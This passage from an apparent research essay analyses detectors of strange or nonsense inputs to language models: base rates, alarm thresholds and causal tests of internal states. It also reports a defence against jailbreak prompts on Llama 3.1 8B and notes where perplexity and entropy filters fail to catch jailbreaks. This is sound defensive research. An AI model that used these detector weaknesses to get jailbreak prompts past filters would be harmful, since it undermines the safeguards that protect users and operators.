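A balanced test set makes a detector's alarms look more trustworthy than they would be in use. Suppose 1% of inputs are strange, and a detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 80 of the 100 strange ones and 990 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 80 of its 1,070 alarms, or about 7.5%, are correct. Yet its AUROC, the usual summary measure, would be about 0.93, which is good, if scores for both kinds of input were normally distributed with equal spread.

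The character-level experiment by Suresh and colleagues shows how much the threshold matters. They flagged texts whose score was a given number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary texts. The last column applies their error rates to a setting where 1% of inputs are strange.

| Threshold | Strange texts caught | False alarms | Correct alarms if 1% are strange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 99.8% | 2.3% | 30% |
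| 3 standard deviations | 88.6% | 0.2% | 82% |

On the balanced test, the lower threshold was more accurate overall (98.8% against 94.2%), but an operator who had to review every alarm would probably prefer the higher threshold. The test conditions also favoured detection, since 80% of the words in the strange texts contained an error.

Measuring such a low false-alarm rate takes many ordinary inputs. At a rate of 0.2%, 400 inputs would produce about one false alarm, too few for a reliable estimate, while 10,000 would produce about 20. The inputs should come from real use and include the short, misspelled and multilingual prompts that caused problems for the perplexity filter. They should also include harmless prompts that resemble the inputs the detector is meant to catch, because the entropy score failed to distinguish jailbreaks from similar harmless prompts.

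### Does the model recognise nonsense?

Even a measure that met all five standards would not show that the model recognises nonsense. A model's internal states can contain information that doesn't affect what the model does. For example, a probe might read the number of tokens in a prompt from those states even if the reply doesn't depend on it. Similarly, later settling could be a by-product of rare tokens or a nearly tied prediction.

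An operator who only wants a warning may not care what causes the timing difference. The cause matters for the stronger claim that the model treats nonsense as a separate kind of input, and it could also affect how well the detector keeps working. If the timing difference is a by-product, a later training run might remove it without changing how the model replies to nonsense.

A causal experiment would change the model's internal states while keeping the text the same. Researchers would first find the component of those states that goes with late settling on nonsense. They would add it to the states of an ordinary prompt to check whether the model starts asking what the user meant, and remove it from the states of a nonsense prompt to check whether the model stops asking. Random changes of the same size would serve as a control, since almost any large disturbance can alter a reply. The experiment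 would test the component rather than the delay, because settling depth is only a summary of the states and can't be set directly.

Suresh and colleagues tried a related intervention on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained small additions to the attention layers so that successful jailbreak prompts activated features more like those activated by prompts the model had refused. On 1,988 new prompts, the jailbreak success rate fell from 46% to 7%. Refusals of harmless requests did not increase, and accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell by only 0.09 percentage points. This is good evidence that changing these states can change behaviour. But training towards the average state of refused prompts might also teach the model to refuse by another route.

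The same method gave a less specific result on passages containing speech-recognition errors. Training the model to process them more like clean passages raised the share of exactly correct answers from 49.5% to 58.3%. But the share for clean passages also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%, so most of the gain may not come from correcting a response to unfamiliar text. Training a second copy towards randomly chosen target features, on the same passages and for the same number of steps, would show how much of the gain depends on which features are targeted.
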